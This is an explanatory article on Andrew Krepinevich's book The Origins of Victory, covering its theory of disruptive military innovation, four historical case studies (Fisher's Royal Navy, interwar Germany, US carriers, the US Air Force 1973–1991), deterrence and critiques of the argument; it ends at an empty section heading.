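# Andrew Krepinevich's The Origins of Victory (2023): thesis, historical cases and reception

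## What does the book argue?

*The Origins of Victory: How Disruptive Military Innovation Determines the Fates of Great Powers* is a book on military change by the American defence analyst Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr., published by Yale University Press in March 2023. Krepinevich argues that warfare goes through occasional periods of radical change, and that the military that first masters the new way of fighting gains a potentially decisive advantage over its rivals. In his account, most of the work that determines who will be first happens in peacetime. He thinks the world is in such a period now, and that the United States, which led the last change, is poorly placed to lead this one.

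The main text is about 440 pages in print and has two parts. Part I describes the present and the near future. Part II examines four militaries that changed successfully: the Royal Navy before the First World War, the German army between the wars, the US Navy as it adopted the aircraft carrier, and the US Air Force between Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Krepinevich deals mostly with conventional war, as Joshua Huminski notes in *Targeting Victory in a Time of Change* (2023), and only briefly with nuclear conflict.

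### From Soviet theory to the 2023 book

Krepinevich spent 21 years as a US Army officer. Near the end of that career he joined the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, under its director Andrew Marshall. In the mid-to-late 1970s Marshall's office had noticed Soviet officers writing about a coming fundamental change in warfare. Marshall later recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that the Americans were building the new sensors and guided weapons, while the Soviets were theorising about where these would lead.

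Soviet plans for a war against NATO relied on superior numbers and successive waves of attacking forces, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that the American weapons threatened both. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, head of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that the new systems could increase the destructive potential of conventional weapons at least tenfold and bring their effects close to those of weapons of mass destruction. *A disruptive path to victory in The Origins of Victory* (2024), a review on the blog Rocky Mountain Navy, quotes the passage.

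Marshall asked Krepinevich to find out whether the Soviets were right. On 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign against Iraq, the two men were already discussing how to recognise a new "blitzkrieg". Krepinevich circulated his assessment in July 1992 (the 2002 publication is the same text with new introductions). His answer was a qualified yes. He argued that the Gulf War had given a glimpse of the new warfare, as the battle of Cambrai had of tank warfare in 1917, but that the United States had needed nearly six months to connect its systems well enough to realise a fraction of their potential. He thought the change might take another one or two decades and that the parallel, if there was one, was with the early 1920s.

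He covered a longer history two years later in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), an essay for *The National Interest*. There he counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, starting with the English archers and Swiss pikemen who ended the dominance of heavy cavalry. He also argued that wars and revolutions in warfare are separate things, a point on which the 2023 book depends. The Second World War convinced most armies and navies that tanks and carriers had changed warfare, but Germany, Japan and the United States had developed the new methods before the war.

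Much of the framework was therefore thirty years old when the book appeared. The 1992 assessment already contained the definition, the emphasis on organisation over gadgets and the comparison with the interwar years. The book adds far more evidence. Its four cases fill pages 166 to 399, according to the table of contents, with 88 pages on the Royal Navy alone, whereas the assessment gave such episodes a few sentences each. Krepinevich draws from the cases a list of traits that successful innovators share, and he measures today's American forces against it. The American position has also changed since 1992, when the United States was leading a revolution and had to work out how to exploit it. The problem in 2023 is how to cope with rivals who have caught up while another revolution may be starting.

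### The terms

Krepinevich uses "military revolution" to mean a change in the character of war that makes forces fighting in the new way far more effective than those fighting in the old. Under the more exact 1994 definition, militaries build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts (descriptions of how a force will fight to solve a given problem) and a changed organisation. Their effectiveness rises dramatically as a result, often tenfold or more. Technology, systems, concepts and organisation are all necessary, and none is sufficient alone.

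The definition covers both slow and fast changes. The shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships with turbine engines took about half a century, while the introduction of nuclear weapons, along with their missiles and doctrine, took about fifteen years. Krepinevich compares the process to water, which cools gradually and then turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. In the same way, improvements accumulate until the old measures of military worth stop working.

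*Disruptive innovation* is the effort to bring about such a change by replacing the existing way of fighting, whereas ordinary innovation improves performance within it. Building a better battleship is ordinary innovation, while building a fleet around aircraft carriers, so that battleships no longer decide battles, is disruptive.

The revolution that Krepinevich has followed since 1990 centres on the reconnaissance-strike complex, a term from Soviet military thought. Sensors on satellites, aircraft and drones find a target, and a communications network combines their reports and passes the location to a precise long-range weapon that can reach it. The sensors then check whether the strike worked. These components already existed separately, but joining them lets a force attack many important targets across a whole country almost at once, where older armies had to fight their way towards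 them in sequence. The book calls this precision warfare. A way of fighting becomes a *mature regime* once at least two major powers have mastered it, ending its pioneer's monopoly.

Historians often use "military revolution" to mean something bigger than Krepinevich does. John F. Morris, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, summarises the scheme of MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, who reserve the term for upheavals that transform states and societies as well as their armies. They count five since about 1618: the creation of the modern state, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War (which combined the first three) and nuclear weapons with ballistic missiles. They call changes confined to the military "revolutions in military affairs", and most of what Krepinevich describes would fit that label. He used it himself for a time, but explained in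 2002 that he had switched to "military revolution" because it was closer to scholarly usage and free of Soviet associations.

### The thesis, step by step

1. **Technology opens a possibility.** New technologies mature, often several together and often within reach of more than one country. By themselves they change little.
2. **A military turns the possibility into a new way of fighting.** It works out an operational concept and reorganises itself to carry the concept out. This is where most militaries fail. In the 1992 assessment Krepinevich put many missed chances down to a want of new concepts and organisation, since the leaders concerned had often noticed the technology.
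3. **The first to do so gains a large advantage.** "Silver medals are not awarded to those who come in second", he writes in the book.
4. **Rivals catch up.** They copy the new methods or find ways to counter them, and the regime matures. The historian Richard Overy, in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (2024), gives the German case: by 1945 the Allies had all adopted the combination of tanks and aircraft that had beaten France, with far more of both.
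5. **The cycle restarts.** Another group of technologies matures and the race begins again. Krepinevich suggested in 1992 that the intervals might be getting shorter.

The argument depends most on the third step, and Krepinevich's own earlier work shows that this step does not always happen. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to exploit railways and rifled weapons, and neither gained much advantage over the other. The United States and Japan both saw what aircraft carriers could do, so neither dominated at sea as Germany did on land from 1939 to 1942. Of the patterns he described in 1992, only Germany's gave one power a decisive lead because its rivals had chosen wrongly. The "potentially decisive advantage" is therefore only potential, because a military must be first and its rivals must also be late.

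### The long-run trend and the nuclear exception

Krepinevich identifies four periods of disruptive change since the mid-nineteenth century, which Iraj Abid lists in a review for the journal *CISS Insight*: the Railroad, Rifle and Telegraph Revolution; the Fisher Revolution at sea, named after the British admiral Jackie Fisher; the Interwar Revolution of mechanisation, aviation and radar; and the Precision-Warfare Revolution. He argues that over these periods militaries have come to prize speed, range and precision over armour and firepower (p. 41 of the print edition, cited in Shah Muhammad's 2024 review).

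The first period already fits this pattern. Railways let armies mobilise and move faster and spared soldiers long marches, the telegraph let commanders direct them from a distance, and rifled weapons were accurate at longer range. Sean Durns recounts in the Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog* how Prussia exploited this combination early to defeat France and unite Germany. Massed fire largely makes up for poor aim, so better aim makes much of it unnecessary. For the latest period, Durns quotes General Buster Glosson, who directed the planning of the 1991 air campaign. Glosson reckoned that two F-117 stealth aircraft with four bombs could do what two raids of 300 B-17 bombers had failed to do to the German town of Schweinfurt with 3,000 bombs in the Second World War.

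Armour becomes less important for a related reason. Graham Todd (2024), in *Guest Book Review*, summarises the aim of any military revolution in the book as finding and striking the enemy before the enemy can do the same. Krepinevich calls finding, identifying and tracking the enemy *scouting*, and denying the enemy the same knowledge *counter-scouting*. Armour helps a ship or a tank survive a hit, but a force that sees and shoots farther than its opponent takes fewer hits, and it can stay fast because it carries less weight.

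Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern. They were an enormous leap in firepower, and Krepinevich also calls their arrival the Firepower Revolution. By Abid's account, he sets them apart mainly because they changed the purpose of war. The other revolutions made some militaries better at winning, but nuclear weapons can destroy so much that war between nuclear-armed states no longer serves a political goal. They also spread differently. In 1992 Krepinevich had used them as his example of a technology whose payoff was so obvious that every state with the need and the means quickly joined the race. The value of the aircraft carrier was less obvious, and many admirals had to be persuaded of it.

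### The present: a matured revolution and perhaps a new one

The United States began with a near monopoly on precision warfare and kept it longer than many analysts expected. In the early 1990s they assumed that precision strike would spread quickly and that wars between advanced militaries would become long-distance duels between opposing reconnaissance-strike complexes. *Precision Strike*, a study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank Krepinevich used to run, later found that this had not happened. Durns notes that Russia and China had economic troubles of their own and that the American lead held for more than a decade.

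In *The Origins of Victory* (2023), Krepinevich argues that serious rivals to the United States in precision warfare have now emerged. China and Russia both studied the American campaigns from 1991 onward, and both built precise long-range weapons and countermeasures against American strengths. Krepinevich gives more weight to China. According to Overy, he draws on Chinese strategy documents that set out plans for a reconnaissance-strike force modelled on the one the United States pioneered, and he points to China's anti-satellite exercises. American forces depend on satellites to communicate, so an attack in space could cripple them in the Western Pacific before a battle began. Krepinevich expects them to face an anti-access/area-denial problem there, meaning that an opponent has enough sensors and missiles to inflict heavy losses on forces that enter the region or operate inside it. It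 remains unclear how far China has caught up. The Hudson Institute, announcing Krepinevich's presentation of the book in July 2023, described China as "rapidly closing the gap", if it had not already erased it.

Krepinevich also discusses a possible further revolution. The publisher's description lists artificial intelligence, synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms), quantum computing and additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. Abid adds directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic missiles, for which the United States, China and Russia are competing. Hypersonic missiles continue the old trend most plainly, because they are very fast, manoeuvre on unusual paths that make them hard to intercept, and strike with great force from speed alone. Krepinevich is more tentative here than about precision warfare. Abid calls this part of the book speculation about an "overlapping"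 successor, and Overy finds Krepinevich not quite clear on whether the new technologies amount to another revolution or extend the existing one. Either way, the United States may not be first this time, and it has to work out what the new warfare would look like before its rivals do.

Krepinevich gives AI the most attention of these technologies because it could affect every part of the reconnaissance-strike complex. His most concrete example, on page 94 of the print edition, is a swarm of drones that does the scouting, command and striking itself. The swarm would take less time to hit a target after finding it than the separate units that now do these jobs, because no report would have to travel to a headquarters and back. He expects AI to matter greatly in cyber operations too, and warns that militaries that do not adopt it will be at a substantial disadvantage. But he cautions that the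 reasoning of AI systems is opaque, so a commander may be unable to tell why a system recommends an attack, and that automated strike systems such as drones could lower the threshold for starting a conflict. Unlike nuclear technology, AI is in use almost everywhere, in civilian life as much as in armies.

The book does not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Rocky Mountain Navy infers that Krepinevich submitted the text in late 2021. Annett and Giordano reported in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that by January 2026 the Pentagon was planning to run commercial language models such as Grok on its classified networks. Analysts still disagree on whether the revolution has happened. The Center for a New American Security (2026) held in June that drones and AI are transforming warfare and that the United States will not have the lead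 in them that it had in stealth and precision weapons. Layton Mandle (2026) argued in August that drones and AI-enabled targeting have not reshaped war and that a revolution may depend on full autonomy.

### Why he thinks deterrence is getting harder

Part I ends with a chapter on deterrence, the effort to stop a rival from acting by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A state can deter through denial, by convincing the rival that the action would probably fail, or through punishment, by convincing it that the losses would exceed the gains. Krepinevich had already argued that both are weakening in *The Eroding Balance of Terror*, a 2019 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. *The Decline of Deterrence*, a longer study from the Hudson Institute, the think tank where he is a senior fellow, gives much the same reasons that reviewers attribute to the book.

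During the Cold War the United States had one main opponent to deter. Now it faces China and Russia as well as smaller nuclear powers, and Overy counts at least nine nuclear states in all. Arrangements that kept a rivalry between two powers stable do not work among more. Parity is the clearest example, because three powers cannot each have an arsenal equal to the other two combined.

Precise conventional weapons can now destroy some targets that once required nuclear ones, much as Ogarkov foresaw. This blurs the line between conventional and nuclear war that both sides used to understand. Western leaders may believe that nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons, while some Chinese and Russian leaders regard certain types as usable in a major conventional war, so each side could misjudge how far the other would go. Cyberattacks could also make a government doubt its warning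 and command systems. It may then give more commanders the authority to launch, and any of them may be more willing to take risks than the national leader. Short distances between nuclear states cut warning time, which also encourages governments to delegate launch authority.

Time pressure also favours whoever shoots first. Krepinevich reported in 1992 that Russian theorists had drawn this conclusion from the reconnaissance-strike complex. A defender who waits for the attack may lose the means to resist it, so defence might have to begin with a pre-emptive strike.

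In space, in cyberspace and on the seabed, attacking is cheaper than defending, which undermines deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment is also weaker there because it is hard to establish quickly who attacked. Krepinevich calls the spread of highly destructive means to minor powers and non-state groups the "democratization of destruction". Punishment is especially difficult to threaten against small groups, because they have little territory or industry to strike and some of their members may be willing to die, which leaves only denial to deter them.

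The last set of reasons concerns human judgement. Deterrence assumes that leaders weigh costs, benefits and risks more or less rationally, but four decades of research in the behavioural sciences have found that people often do not. They take greater risks to keep what they regard as theirs than to gain something new, so when both sides in a territorial dispute regard the land as already theirs, both will run high risks for it. Leaders also tend to be optimistic, and may commit more when a venture goes badly. The major powers have not fought one another recently enough to correct this optimism or to show how their newer weapons would perform, so two governments can look at the same balance of forces and each conclude that it would win. The Hudson study does not give up on deterrence, however. Its recommendations include closer study of what individual foreign leaders fear losing, better intelligence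 on who is behind an attack, and realistic large-scale exercises to reduce the uncertainty about what the new weapons can do.

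## What happened in the four historical cases?

The second half of the book presents the evidence for Krepinevich's claim that militaries benefit from being first. He summarised it at a December 2023 hearing on military innovation, saying that all four militaries were the first to change to a new way of fighting and gained enormously from it (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Back to the Future*, 2024). The US Air Force fits that description well. The German army and the US Navy fit it in part, and the Royal Navy hardly fits it at all.

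### The Royal Navy under Fisher

In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy expected to begin a war with a close blockade, stationing warships outside the enemy's ports to keep its fleet in. Battleships in the Channel guarded against invasion, and Britain paid for a navy at least as strong as any two other navies combined. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, describes how this arrangement became harder to sustain around the end of the century. Torpedoes made coastal waters dangerous for big ships. France was building fast armoured cruisers for distant seas, and the scores of elderly British cruisers stationed around the empire could neither catch nor beat them. Replacing all the old cruisers would have been expensive, and meanwhile they tied up sailors who were learning little about modern war. Mines and submarines then added to the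 danger near the coast. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that naval exercises helped convince British officers that a close blockade was no longer possible.

Admiral Sir John "Jackie" Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in 1904. In Krepinevich's account, he wanted fast battle cruisers, with battleship guns but thin armour, to protect trade and the empire, and wireless to send them where they were needed. The blockade would move back to a safer distance. At home, mines, submarines and destroyers would stop an invasion, which was known as flotilla defence. Roncolato (2020) adds that older battleships would back them up and that the scheme was expected to be much cheaper. In a passage that Todd quotes from the book, Fisher wrote, "You don't go into battle to be safe!" He thought speed protected a ship better than armour, because the faster ship can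 choose when and where to fight.

Fisher also had a method for timing new designs, which he called plunging:

1. Britain puts off its next ship for as long as possible and watches what its rivals do.
2. A rival starts building. It can no longer change its design much, and Britain now knows what it has to beat.
3. Britain commits itself to an answer. Fisher wanted a design "50 percent better".
4. British yards build so fast that the new ship is ready as soon as the rival's, or sooner.
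5. The rival has spent its money on the weaker ship and has to start again.

This takes money and very fast shipyards, and Britain had both. By Ross's figures, British-built or British-owned ships carried 80 to 90 percent of ocean trade in the late nineteenth century, and British yards could build warships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's. The navy had used this advantage long before Fisher. As Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee, the navy let France go first with steam propulsion and again with ironclads, to avoid making its own wooden ships obsolete too early, and then outbuilt the French.

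Krepinevich calls this the second-move advantage, and it is hard to square with his line about silver medals. In one afternoon's testimony he said that the Royal Navy was first to the new warfare and that it had profited from going second. Both can be true if "first" means first to have the new kind of fleet in strength, not first to launch such a ship. But that reading changes the advice, because a country with the fastest industry can sometimes safely wait, and going first matters most to a country that could not catch up later. HMS *Dreadnought*, the turbine-driven battleship of 1906 with a main armament entirely of big guns, complicates the case further. Britain went first with it, but the ship made Britain's own older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's, and most of the other leading navies soon had dreadnoughts too.

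The war did not clearly vindicate the new ships. The British and German battle fleets met in strength only once, indecisively, at Jutland in 1916. Overy remarks that this hardly showed the battleship transforming war, and he takes the sinking of the *Prince of Wales* by Japanese aircraft in December 1941 as the symbol of its end. Three British battle cruisers blew up at Jutland, and Ross blames the Admiralty for attaching such ships to the main fleet, where they faced better-protected opponents, when Fisher had meant them to hunt raiders across the oceans. The retired US admiral James Stavridis considers Fisher's work on the submarine more important than the *Dreadnought*, but German submarines did the most damage in the war, and Britain had to answer them with convoys. However, Britain did not need to win at Jutland, because its fleet kept the German one contained while a distant blockade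 slowly wore down the German economy.

Historians have long disputed how much of this Fisher intended. Arthur Marder, whose history was the standard one for decades, credited him with bringing a stagnant navy into the industrial age in time to meet Germany. Jon Sumida and then Nicholas Lambert rejected this account. Sumida argued that Fisher wanted to replace battleships with battle cruisers, largely to save money, and Lambert argued that he wanted flotilla craft to take over the defence of the British Isles. Few surviving documents state these aims outright, which the two revisionists explain by arguing that Fisher disguised his aims and that the Admiralty later destroyed many of the revealing papers.

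*Naval History by Conspiracy Theory* (2015) criticises that reasoning in detail. Fisher created a new Home Fleet, mainly of the newest battleships, and stationed it at the Nore, facing the North Sea. His 1907 war plans sent the best destroyers to watch the German coast so that the British battle fleet could meet the Germans when they came out. Lambert dismisses those plans as a smokescreen, partly because they contain no flotilla defence, but that argument is circular. George Ballard, the respected strategist who oversaw their drafting, described them as serious plans that the Admiralty had officially accepted. Only about 2 percent of the Admiralty's registered files survive, but the registers still list what once existed, so a historian who alleges a cover-up ought to be able to name the missing files.

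Krepinevich leans towards Lambert. When asked at the hearing for a case study that the Secretary of Defense should read, he chose Lambert's book on Fisher. If Lambert's critics are right, much of Fisher's work went into building a better battle fleet, which is ordinary innovation by Krepinevich's own definition. The case is not much stronger if Lambert is right, because Ross, who accepts most of the revisionist account, concludes that the navy never adopted Fisher's strategy. Either way, Britain went to war in 1914 with a fleet built around battleships. The chapter provides good evidence that fast shipyards are valuable, but only weak evidence that the first military to change wins.

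### Germany between the wars

On the Western Front in the First World War, attackers could often break into a trench line but seldom get through it, because the defender brought up reserves by rail and formed a new line faster than tired infantry could advance on foot. After Germany lost the war, the Treaty of Versailles left it with a small army and no tanks or military aircraft. Under General Hans von Seeckt, the army kept a core of highly trained officers and spent several years studying what had gone wrong. According to *The Origins of Victory*, these officers drew on Germany's infiltration tactics from the last year of the war, British writing about tanks, and cooperation with the Soviet Union.

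The Germans planned to break through at one point and keep going. Tanks concentrated on a narrow front made the gap. Radios let commanders direct units on the move, and aircraft bombed whatever held them up, because heavy artillery could not keep pace. The tanks then had to get so far into the rear that the defender could not form another line. The Germans designed their tanks for this purpose. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that they gave up some armour and firepower for speed and range, and according to Shah Muhammad's review, the book contrasts this with the French, who chose armour and firepower. In the autumn of 1937 the German army tested a panzer division, its new armoured formation, in a field exercise. Krepinevich says the officers who watched could hardly believe what it did, and he doubts that a study or a war game could have convinced them in the same way.

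In May 1940 German armour came through the Ardennes, crossed the Meuse at Sedan and drove to the Channel behind the best Allied armies. France, which had held out for four years in the First World War, fell in six weeks. The same method could not defeat Britain, an island, or the Soviet Union, where the distances were too great. According to Todd, the book itself describes both limits. Overy adds that the lessons of 1918 were available to every country that had fought. He also points to the guided weapons, rockets and cruise missiles that Germany developed during the war without benefit, which fits Krepinevich's own view of technology.

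The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser raises a more basic objection in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*. He argues that Germany had no blitzkrieg doctrine in 1940. Its leaders expected a long war, and the plan to attack through the Ardennes was a gamble that many senior officers disliked. Much of the speed of the advance came from commanders like Heinz Guderian, who pushed ahead faster than their superiors wanted. In Frieser's view, the success surprised the Germans, who then turned it into a doctrine and relied on it against the Soviet Union, where it failed.

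Much of Krepinevich's case still holds. Guderian could not have raced to the coast without panzer divisions, radios and officers used to acting on their own judgement, all of which Germany had developed in peacetime. But the size of the victory depended on a plan that the Germans settled only a few months beforehand, and on French mistakes. At the hearing, the historian Arthur Herman recalled that the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, was delighted to learn that the Germans were attacking, because he thought he had worked out how to beat them. Even with Germany's peacetime innovations, a better French deployment might have turned 1940 into a long campaign.

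### The US Navy and the aircraft carrier

Between the world wars, American naval officers expected a war with Japan to take them across the Pacific. They planned to win it with the battle line, a column of battleships firing at an enemy within sight. At first they used aircraft only to scout and report where the shells fell. But aircraft could fly much farther than guns could shoot, so a ship carrying enough of them might sink a battleship without coming within range of its guns. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether aircraft could find ships reliably, carry heavy enough bombs or leave a deck fast enough for this to work.

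The US Navy spent almost twenty years finding out how best to use aircraft carriers. Officers war-gamed Pacific campaigns at the Naval War College in Newport, and the fleet tested ideas at sea in large exercises called Fleet Problems. Joseph Reeves used the *Langley*, a converted coal ship that served as an experimental carrier, to work out how to launch and recover aircraft quickly and so operate many more of them. In one exercise the carrier *Saratoga* made a mock raid on the Panama Canal, an early sign that carriers could strike independently. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that the Navy built carriers of several sizes because it did not know what kind it wanted, and developed level bombers, dive bombers and torpedo bombers because it did not know which would hit ships best. The battleship admirals, whom he calls the gun club, opposed the aviators throughout.

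According to *The Origins of Victory*, even Pearl Harbor did not immediately settle the argument over carriers and battleships. The battles of 1942 did far more to settle it. In the Coral Sea in May, two fleets fought without their ships sighting each other. At Midway a month later, American dive bombers destroyed four Japanese carriers. Finding the enemy first now mattered more than gunnery, and at Midway American codebreakers had told their fleet roughly where to look. The new way of fighting was still incomplete. Carriers could do little at night and were easy to damage. They needed radar, fighter cover and escorts to survive, and supply ships that moved with them to stay at sea for months. The Navy learned to combine all this largely during the war, which qualifies the claim that peacetime work is decisive.

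Overy objects that the Americans were imitating the Japanese, who already had a carrier fleet. "Imitating" is too strong, because the *Langley* entered service in 1922, the same year as Japan's first carrier, and the two navies developed the idea side by side. But the Japanese were ahead in at least one respect in 1941, when they sent six carriers against Pearl Harbor as a single force. The Americans usually sent theirs out singly or in pairs at that time. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* likewise treats the American and Japanese navies as the two that embraced carriers. It argues that the Royal Navy fell behind because its command structure and doctrine did not keep up with its early lead in the technology.

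Neither navy was clearly first, and production separated them after Midway. Overy, citing Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, stresses that new technology had to arrive in large numbers to bring success. Krepinevich agrees about the facts but counts the ability to outproduce a rival quickly as part of innovation. That is reasonable for a strategist, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a navy can then seem more innovative just because its country has a larger economy. Overy also argues that carriers were only one part of the Pacific war, and that the ability to land armies on defended shores was arguably a major innovation too.

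### The US Air Force from Vietnam to the Gulf War

The New York Journal of Books review notes that the Air Force that went to Vietnam had organised itself around nuclear bombers. It lost many aircraft there to missiles, guns and fighters, and its pilots had too little realistic training in air combat. In 1973 the Israeli air force, flying mostly American types, suffered heavy losses to Soviet-made missiles in the first days of the Yom Kippur War. In a war in Central Europe, NATO would have faced denser defences of the same kind. The Soviets had an integrated air defence system there, in which radars, command posts, missiles, guns and fighters shared information, so an aircraft that escaped one would run into the next. The usual tactic was to slip past such defences, often by flying low under the radar, and to surround a few bombers with a large escort.

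The Air Force changed its training first. Red Flag, an exercise that began in 1975 over the Nevada desert, sent crews against "aggressor" pilots who flew as the Soviets did, so that crews could survive their early mistakes. Over the next fifteen years, the Air Force added the F-117 stealth aircraft, which radar could hardly detect, improved versions of the laser-guided bombs that had proved effective late in the Vietnam War, and radar aircraft that tracked movements in the air and on the ground. General Bill Creech, who ran Tactical Air Command from 1978 to 1984, wanted a force that could strike precisely at any hour and in any weather. He and like-minded officers also concluded that the Air Force would have to disable modern air defences, because it would lose too many aircraft trying to slip past them.

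On the first night of the air campaign against Iraq in January 1991, stealth aircraft bombed command and communications centres while other forces attacked radars and missile sites. The Iraqi air defence network broke into batteries that could not support one another, and non-stealth aircraft could then attack with small losses. Todd describes this as a successful first-move advantage, and it is the clearest one in the book. The Soviets had foreseen this change in warfare but had not built the forces for it, and Iraq had no way to counter it.

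Overy reports from the book that only 10 percent of American bombs and missiles in 1991 were precision-guided but that they did about 85 percent of the damage, and that the guided share had reached 60 percent by the 2003 war. If both 1991 figures are right, the average guided weapon did about fifty times as much damage as the average unguided one (85 divided by 10, against 15 divided by 90). The 10 percent figure is about right, perhaps slightly high. The US General Accounting Office, which evaluated the air campaign in 1997, put the share at about 8 percent. The 85 percent figure is much less certain, because there is no common scale for a wrecked bunker and a demoralised infantry division, and because crews saved their guided bombs for targets where a hit would matter and be visible.

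General Glosson's Schweinfurt comparison, which the Washington Free Beacon quotes, implies that one guided bomb could do the work of 750 unguided ones. It assumes that all four of the F-117s' bombs would hit. The Pentagon claimed a hit rate of about 80 percent for the F-117 in the Gulf, but the General Accounting Office could support only 41 to 60 percent. At those rates, four hits would take seven to ten bombs, and the ratio would fall to between 300 and 430 to one. Glosson was also comparing the potential of two aircraft with the results of two real raids that had failed under heavy attack. Still, a ratio in the hundreds is far above the tenfold gain that Krepinevich requires for a military revolution, at least for fixed targets.

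*The Origins of Victory* counts the difficulty of hitting moving targets among the limits of 1991, because a mobile missile launcher could leave before the report of its position reached an aircraft in range. Iraq was also a much weaker opponent than the Soviet Union, which the Air Force had prepared to fight, so the war could not show how the new methods would have fared against Soviet forces. Skill also explains some of the result. Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee that a general, Colin Powell as he remembered it, said after the war that he would have swapped equipment with the Iraqis but not troops.

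## What do successful militaries do in peacetime, and how does the United States compare?

After the four cases, the tenth chapter of *The Origins of Victory* lists the traits Krepinevich believes the winners shared before they went to war. He warns that no single formula suits every military.

### The traits and how they work

Todd regards a guiding vision as the most critical trait. The vision sets out what the military is trying to do and how it could do it more effectively. It matters most at the start, when the new weapons are still poor. The carrier *Langley* was slow and carried flimsy biplanes, and an admiral who judged carriers by its performance in 1922 had little reason to build more. Its supporters had to imagine what a better ship with better aircraft could do to a battleship.

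A reformer also has to stay in office long enough to defend the vision. William Moffett headed the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics for twelve years, and Creech ran Tactical Air Command for six. An officer with a normal tour of two or three years can start a reform but will rarely see the results, and opponents can wait for the next chief. Even six years covers only part of the work, since Creech left more than six years before the Gulf War. Reformers therefore have to promote younger officers who will carry on, as Fisher did with his protégés, known as the Fishpond.

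A military next needs a precisely defined operational challenge and a concept for meeting it. Krepinevich writes, in a passage that Joshua Huminski quotes in the Diplomatic Courier, that a military's chances improve the more exactly it defines the problem. German officers in the 1920s could work on how to get through a trench line before the defender's reserves arrived, because they could test an answer in the field and see whether it failed. A goal like "dominance in all domains" is too vague to test in this way. According to Muhammad (2024), in *Book Review*, officers then analyse the concept, war-game it and experiment with it, and what they learn leads to new doctrine and a new organisation.

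A military that changes how it plans to fight must also change how it measures effectiveness, because those measures determine which weapons get money and which officers get promoted. An aircraft carrier is almost worthless when judged by weight of shellfire. The US Air Force used to count the aircraft in a strike, which made a lone stealth aircraft with two bombs look weak. It looked much better once the Air Force counted weapons delivered on target. Battleship officers and bomber pilots had reason to defend the old measures, since the new ones showed that their specialities were losing value.

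Exercises are the main way to find out whether a concept works. Those that Krepinevich admires, such as the Fleet Problems and Red Flag, let officers fail when the consequences were still small. A service learns much less from an exercise it designs to show off a weapon it already wants to buy.

Krepinevich advises militaries to try several options on a small scale until they know which they need. He calls this "wildcatting", after the oil prospectors who drill test wells in unproven ground. A navy, for example, might build small numbers of two or three types of ship before mass-producing any of them. Arms treaties sometimes forced this caution on militaries by accident. Versailles kept Germany from filling its depots with tanks that would soon have been obsolete, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the US Navy from spending the decade on new battleships. A modest share of new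 units can also be enough to win. In 1940, Germany had only ten panzer divisions in an army of well over a hundred divisions.

The last trait is speed, which Fisher's plunging depended on. A military that has waited for the right design must then field it and train people to use it before its rivals can respond.

Krepinevich estimates that the whole process takes a decade or two. Militaries spend much of that time on false starts and waiting for technology to mature. Big exercises happen once or twice a year, and each one changes what the next should test. Militaries have to do this work before a war because the losing side may not have time to catch up. France, for example, was defeated in six weeks in 1940. The US Navy did learn much about carrier warfare while fighting Japan, but it was protected by an ocean and had far more shipyards than Japan did.

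### Would failures show the same traits?

All four of Krepinevich's militaries succeeded, so his cases cannot show whether others had the same traits and failed. At least one military, the Royal Air Force, had two of the traits and did badly. Hugh Trenchard led it for more than ten years after the First World War and had a clear vision that bombers would decide the next war. Before that war, the RAF did little to test whether its crews could find a target in the dark. In 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of photographs from night raids, found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The RAF's failure supports Krepinevich's point about exercises, but it also shows that a long tenure and a firm vision can keep a mistake from being corrected for many years.

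Part of the list is also true by definition. Krepinevich defines a military revolution partly by its new concepts, so any military that carries one out must have had new concepts. Only tenure, exercises, hedging and speed can be tested against evidence.

In a proper test, a researcher would choose militaries by their starting point, before looking at how they fared. The sample could be every major army that had access to tanks, radios and aircraft in 1920. The researcher would fix the criteria in advance, score each army on peacetime evidence alone, and then check whether the high scorers did better in their first campaigns. The study would also have to account for wealth, geography and the quality of the opponent. With perhaps half a dozen great powers in each military revolution, the sample would be too small for a conclusive result, but it might show which traits matter most.

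Two political scientists had already offered competing explanations of why militaries change. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) compares Britain, France and Germany between the wars, so its cases include a failure. Posen argues that military organisations prefer to keep doing what they know, and that civilians force them to change when war looks likely, often with the help of a maverick officer. In the late 1930s, British ministers pushed for more fighters when the RAF's leaders preferred bombers, and the fighters later won the Battle of Britain.

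Stephen Rosen disagrees in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argues that civilians and mavericks rarely have enough influence inside a service, and that change comes when respected senior officers create a new career path, so that young officers who specialise in the new way of fighting can reach high rank. One of his main examples is naval aviation, where a 1926 law reserved the command of carriers for aviators and gave ambitious young officers a reason to learn to fly. Rosen's explanation also accounts for the slow pace of change, because those officers needed about a generation to reach the top.

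Krepinevich is closer to Rosen than to Posen. In *The Origins of Victory*, military insiders bring about most of the change and civilians mainly help them, as when Harold Brown and William Perry backed stealth and precision weapons at the Pentagon in the late 1970s. If Posen is right, a president or Congress should be ready to overrule the generals, whereas on Rosen's view they would do better to look at who gets promoted.

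### The verdict on the United States

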